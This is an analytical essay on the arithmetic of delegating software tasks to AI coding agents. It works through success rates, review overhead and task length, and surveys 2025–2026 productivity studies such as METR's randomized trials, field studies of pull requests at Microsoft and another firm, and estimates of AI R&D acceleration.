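The invoice button took its developer two hours to build by hand, compared with 10 minutes to describe and 20 minutes to check. That overhead is a quarter of the time by hand, so the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time to save any. At 46%, OpenAI's October success rate for tasks of two to four hours, the expected time is 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79 of the time by hand. That saves 21%, or about 25 minutes, a speed-up of 1.27. At 35%, the rate for tasks of four to eight hours, the same proportion of overhead gives a saving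 of 10%, a speed-up of 1.11. Even an agent that never failed would give a speed-up of only 4, because the overhead would remain.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. That is true for work that goes straight to a customer. But if someone checks the work and finds every failure, an agent that succeeds half the time still saves a quarter of the hours in this example.

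*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to professional tasks from 44 occupations. On a set of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. GPT-5 produced a draft about 90 times as fast as an expert, but graders preferred its draft to the expert's only 39% of the time. After including the time to review drafts and redo failures, the speed-up was 1.12 times. Using GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, took longer than doing the work by hand. Current models would do better, but the review time may not have changed much. The 109 minutes may be too high, because the graders were comparing at least two pieces of work, but it also leaves out the time to write the instruction.

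If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the estimated speed-up for GPT-5 rises to 1.39. This assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think that is too pessimistic, since a professional would improve the prompt after each failure. But if the prompt stays the same, it is probably too optimistic. In the earlier example based on GPT-5's coding results, a second attempt succeeded only one time in six. Checking a second attempt at the invoice button would take 20 minutes, a sixth of the two hours, so retrying would save no time on average.

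### What a failure costs

The formula assumes that a failed draft is worthless and that the person notices every failure. Changing either assumption can matter as much as a better model. This illustration keeps the overhead at a quarter of h, except where tests replace the human check:

| Assumption | Time saved at 46% success | Time saved at 35% success |
|---|---|---|
| Person redoes every failure from scratch | 21% | 10% |
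| A failed draft saves half the work | 48% | 43% |
| Person spends an extra fifth of h on each failed draft before giving up | 10% | −3% |
| Automatic tests replace the human check | 38% | 27% |
| Person misses half the failures | 48%, before the cost of the faults | 43%, before the cost of the faults |

Making failed drafts half usable saves as much time as raising the success rate from 46% to 73%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated that GPT-5's speed-up on GDPval is 1.12 if every losing draft needs a complete redo and 3.56 if repairs take no time. The actual speed-up may be somewhere in between. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts again, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the rest described usable work. If the expert redid only the bad or catastrophic drafts, the speed-up would be about 2.2.

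*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) applies the same test to rough spreadsheet drafts, adding up the time to prompt for, understand and repair them. It also points out that a draft can be worth having if it lets a less skilled, lower-paid person finish the job.

The second and last rows of the table have the same numbers, so a manager who looked only at timesheets couldn't tell half-usable drafts from unnoticed failures. A developer who misses a failure avoids h hours of rework, but someone has to deal with the fault later, so time is saved overall only if that takes less than h hours. If the export shows cancelled invoices to customers, sorting it out could easily take more than two hours.

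Lijo suggests reporting the time saved per task divided by the number of extra faults per task, which is how long a fault can take to fix before it cancels the saving. For example, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did badly at it. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% without AI. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

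The worker who saves time by using AI may not be the one most harmed by its errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers redo only the errors they find, so checking less reduces their workload. If an error harms the employer more than the worker, a rational worker may delegate more and check less than the employer would want. Workers who are bad at finding errors are the most likely to do this. The model also predicts that being slightly worse at finding errors can lead a worker to stop checking altogether. These results are theoretical and don't show how often this happens.

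### Why checking time falls slowly

Drafts from better AI models should need less checking, but Lijo's mathematical model suggests that checking time falls only with the logarithm of the failure rate. It assumes that a draft has at most one important fault, and that each extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding that fault if it hasn't been found yet.

Suppose a fault in the invoice export takes an average of five minutes to find, two hours to redo and ten hours to deal with if the developer misses it. By Lijo's formula, the developer should check for about 20 minutes when the agent fails 54% of the time, and for about 8 minutes when it fails a tenth as often. The developer should stop checking only when the failure rate is about 1% or less, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take nearly 290 consecutive fault-free drafts, all checked. Until then, a better agent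 makes the work faster, but about as many faults get through as before.

A faster way to find faults helps with both. For a task like rebuilding a program to match an existing one, automatic tests can do nearly all the checking. For ordinary features, tests miss much of what a maintainer would object to, so the 38% and 27% savings in the table are probably unachievable.

An AI reviewer could do some of the checking if it looks up the figures. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer corrected all 12. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. This was a small test of one model on planted errors, but it suggests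 that an AI reviewer may catch few errors when it is told the work is more reliable than it is.

### The best length to delegate

A long task has more hours to save than a short one, but a lower chance of saving them. With the constant-failure-rate formula, p = 2^(−h/T), where T is the agent's 50% horizon, and no overhead, the expected saving is:

h × 2^(−h/T)

The expected time saved is greatest at a task length of h = T/ln 2, or about 1.44T, where the chance of success is 1/e, or 37%. Overhead moves the peak to a shorter task, because the person spends that time whether or not the agent succeeds. If the overhead is a fixed share c of the task length, the peak is where 2^(−h/T) × (1 − h ln 2/T) = c. For c = 0.25, the peak is at about 0.81T, where the chance of success is 57%.

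The table illustrates this for an agent with a 10-hour horizon:

| Task length | Chance of success | Hours saved, no overhead | Hours saved, overhead a quarter of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 87% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 hours | 71% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 8 hours | 57% | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 14 hours | 38% | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 hours | 25% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 40 hours | 6% | 2.5 | −7.5 |

The 1.44T result depends heavily on the formula, which fits recent models poorly. With overhead, though, the choice of curve makes little difference to the largest saving:

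| Curve | Best length, no overhead | Best length, overhead a quarter of h | Saving at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1.44T | 0.8T | 0.26T |
| Falling failure rate (shape 0.6) | 4.3T | 1.2T | 0.25T |
| METR's S-shaped curve (β = 0.6) | no limit | 1.2T | 0.25T |

If the overhead is about a quarter of the task's length, the best single task to delegate is about as long as the agent's 50% horizon, and delegating it saves about a quarter of that horizon on average.

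OpenAI's October success rates fit this pattern. If the typical lengths in its two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and the overhead is a quarter, agents save about 36 minutes on the typical task in the shorter group and 34 minutes in the longer one, even though the longer task takes twice as long by hand. Models also seem to do worse on longer tasks in other kinds of work. In GDPval, their win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily after that.

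Delegating shorter tasks can save more time over a week, even though the best length for a single task is longer. With the 10-hour agent, delegating 40 hours of separate two-hour tasks saves about 25 hours, while delegating 40 hours of eight-hour tasks saves about 13. A developer with plenty of short tasks therefore saves more time by delegating those first. This stops being true when tasks are so short that fixed overhead cancels the savings, such as the few minutes it takes to open a project and remember what it does. If every task has at least 15 minutes of overhead, delegating a 15-minute task can't save any time.

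Both h and T should also be measured in the same person's hours. METR's 50% horizon is about 40 hours of work for a newcomer to the project. If the project's maintainer works five times as fast, the same agent's horizon is about eight hours of the maintainer's work. The largest average saving is then about two hours per task, rather than ten.

### From one task to a whole job

Amdahl's law, which comes from Gene Amdahl's 1967 work on computers with several processors, gives the speed-up for a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

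speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of working hours that people delegate, and k is the speed-up on those hours. If a programmer delegates half of their hours at the 1.27 speed-up from the first example, the whole job goes 1.12 times as fast. If the agent never failed, k would rise to 4 and the whole job would go 1.6 times as fast. Even with no overhead, the whole job could go at most twice as fast.

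When k is 4, the work the programmer didn't delegate takes up 80% of the shortened week, so an even better agent would have little left to speed up. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research, as the least automatable tasks take up more of researchers' effort and limit further progress. As of August, high-level planning still made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

The share of work that people can usefully delegate depends on how their hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated this division for 96 METR tasks with measured human times and for 246 issues from METR's early-2025 study of open-source developers. Three-quarters of the METR tasks take less than 1.3 hours, but tasks of more than four hours account for 74% of the total time.

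The last two rows below are illustrations based on an overhead of a quarter and no delegation of tasks longer than eight hours. The first of these rows uses a success rate of 46% for tasks up to four hours, which is probably too low for the shortest ones, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

| | Open-source issues | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in tasks of up to 4 hours | 68% | 26% |
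| Hours in tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 22% | 37% |
| Hours in tasks of more than 8 hours | 10% | 37% |
| Speed-up for the whole job at 46% and 35% success | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Speed-up if the agent never failed at tasks of up to 8 hours | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Neither set is a fair sample of a programmer's week. The developers in METR's study had to choose issues they expected to take two hours or less, or split up longer ones, so the first column has too few long tasks. METR picked its tasks to test AI models, and the longest with a measured time takes 18.5 hours, so the second column contains no multi-week projects. GDPval's published figures suggest an even larger share of long work. Its 1,320 tasks average 8.6 hours, with quartiles of 2, 4 and 8 hours, so tasks of up to eight hours can make up at most about 41% of the total time.

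Tadepalli estimates that once an agent's horizon is past four hours, each further doubling of the horizon covers about 60% of the remaining hours. If 32% of hours go to tasks longer than four hours, that would leave 13% after one doubling and 5% after two. The estimate is based on 15 METR tasks longer than four hours, and Tadepalli's low and high values imply a share anywhere from 30% to 73%. The estimate also assumes that an agent can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so the hours covered are not the hours that people save.

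### Parallel agents and human attention

The formula leaves out the time the agent spends working, on the assumption that the person does something else in the meantime. Many people use that time to start more agents. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more at once.

Adding agents helps only until the developer has no attention to spare. Each invoice-sized task takes 30 minutes of the developer's attention, so they can delegate at most 16 in an eight-hour day. If they redo the 54% that fail, each task takes an average of 95 minutes of their time, and they finish about five a day instead of the four they could do by hand. One agent is enough to reach that limit if each run takes 25 minutes. If each run took four hours, the developer would need two or three agents and would still finish only about five tasks.

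Supervising many agents may also make each check slower or worse. If switching between projects adds ten minutes per task, the saving falls from 21% to 13% at a 46% success rate, and from 10% to 2% at a 35% success rate. A developer who checks less carefully to avoid losing that time will miss more faults. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi cite evidence that people check less carefully under time pressure and heavy mental load.

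Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that two agents working on the same problem are not as good as two humans, even if one agent can be as good as one human. Once one agent has found the improvements it can, a copy of it will mostly find the same ones. On a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, they estimated that agents could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional effort before needing a stronger model or a better harness to make further progress.

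The number of agents running is therefore a poor measure of output. Popular AI recommends measuring accepted results, the human supervision they took and the cost. A formula that counts only human time leaves out the cost of the AI, which can be large. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported daily bills of up to $23,000.

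### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that a developer with a long backlog doesn't have to redo every failure and can move on to the next task. In the invoice example, delegating 16 tasks a day at 46% success would produce about seven finished features, compared with four by hand. That is a speed-up of 1.8 instead of 1.27, provided the tasks are equally valuable and no particular task has to be done. But the failures stay in the backlog, so the remaining tasks get harder for the agent.

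Agents also make some tasks worthwhile that nobody would have done by hand. If such a task is worth v hours of the person's time, delegating it is worthwhile when p × v is greater than s + r, however long it would take by hand. Suppose an internal dashboard would take ten hours to write but is worth only three hours of the developer's time, so they would not write it by hand. If an agent has a 35% chance of success and needs half an hour of the developer's attention, delegating gives an average net benefit of about 33 minutes. A study of time saved would count this as half an hour lost. Counting each success as ten hours saved would also be misleading, because the dashboard is worth only three.

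Some evidence suggests that organizations are building software they would not have built before. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, 32% said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), who cite the survey in *The Customer Is the Builder*, caution that it doesn't show how much spending the new tools replaced or whether they work reliably. They also cite Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Much of the extra software may therefore be worth little or be useful only to its makers.

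Malo and colleagues also count upkeep as part of the work of building new software. If the dashboard lasts two years and takes the developer an hour a year to maintain, it saves one hour overall instead of three. A 35% chance of saving one hour is worth 21 minutes on average, so it no longer justifies half an hour of attention.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, so it can understate the gain when people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, people can partly substitute one kind of task for another. If AI could do half of the work and had unlimited computing power, the model shows that total research output could rise almost sixfold, compared with a limit of twofold under Amdahl's law. The sixfold figure depends on how easily one kind of research can replace another. Nobody has measured this, and Tadepalli takes the value from another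 economic model. If researchers need every kind of task in fixed proportions, the limit is again twofold.

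## Measured productivity gains from AI coding

In 2026 field studies at two companies, developers who adopted coding agents submitted or merged an estimated 24% to 46% more code changes than they otherwise would have. A randomized trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers by 19%. METR repeated that trial with newer tools, but many developers now refuse to work without AI, which makes the results hard to interpret. The main results of these studies don't separate short tasks from long ones, and the experiments contain few tasks that would take a person more than a day.

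### The 2025 trial

The first experiments found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. A later trial at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm covered 4,867 developers and found an average gain of 26%, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Junior developers got most of that gain, and senior developers who knew their code well got little or none. Both trials tested tools that suggest code or answer questions, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out, so they are weak evidence about agents.

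METR tested AI on ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

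The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% cut. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had spent 80 minutes when they had spent about 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

The same people worked with and without AI, so differences in skill between AI users and others can't explain the result. METR checked 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown. It couldn't rule out some effect of the experiment's design, but the slowdown held up across its analyses. These developers were hard for AI to speed up because they knew their projects well and could work much faster by hand than a newcomer. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because newer models can finish far longer tasks.

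### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, and METR (2026) published the results the following February. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The table also converts each result to a speed-up, where a figure below 1 means that AI slowed people down:

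| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero. METR describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. That may be why *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the original group's estimate was essentially unchanged. In fact, the estimate for the returning developers had changed from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up.

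METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures. Developers who expect AI to help them most are the least willing to do half their tasks without it, so some never joined the experiment. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

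Withholding even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

Other problems probably biased the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the hard ones, the remaining tasks would understate how long work takes without AI. Developers who ran agents in the background also had trouble reporting their time, because they often did unrelated work while they waited. If they counted the waiting as time spent on the task, AI would look slower than it was.

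The size of the bias is hard to estimate. METR notes that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, and that it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people too. Refusing to work without AI shows only that a developer expects to be faster with it, and in 2025 such expectations were badly wrong. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the experiment gives only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

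### Two models on one fixed task

One of METR's ideas for a better experiment was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this idea. Participants tried to make a script that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 did as well after about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did after eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

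This design addresses both kinds of selection, because participants couldn't withhold a task that METR had chosen and nobody had to work without AI. But since everyone had AI, the 1.8 is only the speed-up from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. The speed-up from using Fable 5 instead of no AI would be 1.8 multiplied by the speed-up from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which the pilot didn't measure. For example, if Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast.

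The choice of task also affects the result. Speeding up a script suits agents unusually well because running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that work. The first improvements to a slow script are also usually easier to find than later ones. Two people can therefore finish with similar scripts even though one took half as long, and the ratio of their times might be different at another level of performance. With only one task, the pilot can't show whether the newer model's advantage grows or shrinks with task length.

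### A trial that offered people an agent

Researchers can also avoid refusals by offering AI to some people without forbidding it to anyone. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial of this type that began in March 2026. Anthropic randomly gave Claude Code to 400 social scientists who didn't yet use coding agents, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The people with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

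The participants were not professional programmers, though much of quantitative social science is writing code to clean and analyze data. The trial also measured the effect of access, which is likely smaller than the effect of using an agent regularly. After two months of free access, 42% of the treatment group used AI for analysis, but so did 35% of the control group. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more publications.

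Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't. Since randomly assigned access didn't increase the number of papers, some of that difference may have existed before they started using the tools. The same doubt applies to any study in which people choose whether to use AI.

### Microsoft's engineers

The largest field studies of 2026 count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three authors work. In early 2026, the company offered its engineers two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

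The researchers predicted what early users would have done without the agents from the output of engineers who never tried either one, using data from the 15 months before the rollout to estimate how the two groups' output moved together. Over the four months after the rollout, the early users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, close to the expected zero.

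Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools. The gain over no AI at all could be larger or smaller. The gain from agents showed no clear sign of fading. The estimate was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference well within the noise. By contrast, an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found gains that disappeared by the third month.

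However, engineers who start using a new tool in its first week are probably unusual. Comparing each engineer's own weeks avoids that problem. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. But someone with a lot of code to write that week will use the agent more, and would merge more changes even without it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this result as an association.

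Engineers can evidently benefit from agents that need more than one prompt to finish a task. In a survey of attendees at an internal event, one senior developer said a coding assignment often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, then several more to report errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so an assignment could easily last two hours. The developer still found the agent useful because they could review other people's code or attend meetings between prompts.

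### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without a spending limit. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

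AI can't take credit for all of that rise, because other things changed at the company too. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes among colleagues over the same months. The answer depends on how strict the adjustment is:

| Estimate | Pull requests, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Raw change by April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Each developer before and after AI, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 |
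| Same, adjusted for everything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 |
| Average effect, compared only with developers who had not yet started | 1.14 to 1.18 |

The researchers treat 1.46 as their main estimate. Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the 5% level, and both average over all the months after a developer started, when use was often lighter than in April 2026. The researchers think both figures are too low because the method attributes most of the steep rise in early 2026 to calendar time rather than AI. That is plausible, but the size of the gain then depends on how much of that rise AI caused, which can't be determined from these data.

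People don't seem to have split their work into more pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, though, because an AI may write more of them to do the same thing. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain is too small to distinguish from zero. This is consistent with the 2025 trial, in which developers worked on projects they had known for years. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so their age may not explain the larger gain.

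### More changes than people can review

At the same company, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

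The company reversed merged changes no more often than before, which suggests that the lighter review did no obvious harm. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a serious fault, and poor design may take years to cause trouble. According to *Vibe Coding*, the software vendor Faros AI tracked a much larger group of 22,000 developers and found that the gains in individual output persisted into May 2026. But review time, bugs per developer and production incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

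These counts therefore don't measure speed-ups. If a developer merges 46% more changes but colleagues spend extra hours reviewing or repairing them, the company gains less than 46%. The tools also cost money. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Estimates from transcripts

Transcripts of people's work with a coding agent can provide evidence about productivity gains without requiring anyone to work without AI. Amy Deng of METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff. METR (2026) calculates each person's daily "time savings factor" by dividing the estimated time the work would take without AI by the estimated time it took with AI.

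The study's title, as METR lists it, calls the method a way to "upper bound" productivity gains, and there are good reasons to read the results as upper bounds. The method measures time with AI by counting ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, so half an hour spent silently reading an agent's code may add nothing to the count. It can also err the other way, since a five-second message counts as ten minutes. The transcripts also leave out work that people did without the agent, so the factor can be high even when the gain over the whole week is small.

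A bigger problem is that people do different work once they have AI. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed to produce the code in OpenAI's Codex project. It warns that the resulting time savings are an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. An invented example shows how much these gains can differ. Suppose a developer used to spend a 40-hour week on 20 ordinary tasks, and AI doesn't speed those up at all. But it lets the developer build dashboards like the one in the earlier example, which took ten hours by hand and was worth three, in an hour each. The developer now spends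 36 hours on 18 ordinary tasks and the remaining four hours building four dashboards.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 40 hours by hand ÷ 40 hours with AI | 1.0 |
| New tasks | (36 + 40) hours by hand ÷ 40 hours with AI | 1.9 |
| Value | (36 + 12) hours of value ÷ 40 | 1.2 |

A transcript study measures something like the second row. METR's trials come closer to measuring the first, although some developers told METR that they chose different tasks once they had agents. Employers care about the third row, which is the hardest to measure.

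METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers implied that AI had made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is that large. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their own speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by as much, the true range would be about 0.9 to 1.3. The respondents had more experience with AI than those developers and may have judged better, but nobody timed their work to check.

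### Progress inside AI companies

AI companies have the strongest models and use them heavily, so large gains might appear there first. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. Its November update again tracked lines of code and experiments as outputs of research, alongside a version of the ECI. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with code and experiment output, because research has many other bottlenecks. Experiments are also partly an input to research, so running twice as many may teach a company nothing new if they are badly chosen.

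METR looked at results instead. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured by Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

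METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This figure is for a whole company running huge numbers of agents, so it is a poor guide to how much time one programmer saves.

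The estimate also depends on which data are used and how they are analyzed. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

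Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says the redactions include an analysis of possible bottlenecks (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its findings.

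Google's October report of no significant end-to-end speed-up in its AI research seems to conflict with METR's estimate. Perhaps Anthropic's agents are better or its staff delegate more to them. The two companies' figures also measure different things, since progress on well-specified benchmarks can speed up even if some stages of research don't. And the low end of METR's range, 1.1, is close to what Google reported.

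### Whether the gains depend on task length

OpenAI's agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so the share of time they save should also fall with task length. The productivity studies provide little direct evidence on this. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study, summarized in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), which found smaller gains on complex tasks. However, complex tasks aren't always long, and the study covered older tools.

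METR has published the data from both of its experiments, so researchers could in principle use the 2025 trial to check how the effect varies with task length. But METR kept most long issues out of that trial, and the sample is too small for a precise comparison. The interval for all 246 tasks extends about 18 percentage points on either side of the estimate. It would extend about 26 points for half the tasks, and about 37 for the difference between the shorter and longer halves. So even if AI had slowed the short tasks by 19% and sped up the long ones by 10%, the trial could easily have missed the difference. Narrowing the 37 points to 10 would take about 14 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,400.

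The second experiment is larger, but developers may have withheld the tasks that matter most here. The developer who withheld 20-hour issues expected AI to do them ten times as fast, a far greater gain than the experiment found on submitted tasks. If many long tasks are like that, gains might grow with length, contrary to what the success rates suggest. It seems more likely that developers withhold the long tasks they already know AI can do and submit the others.

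Field studies have plenty of data, but they usually don't record how long each task would take a person. A pull request might represent ten minutes' work or a week's. Median pull request size grew at the company that tried to double its output, and Microsoft engineers commented that they took on larger changes than before, which suggests the gains aren't confined to tiny fixes. To learn more, a company could have developers estimate how long each task would take by hand before they choose whether to use an agent. It could then compare the estimates with the hours the developers and their reviewers spent.
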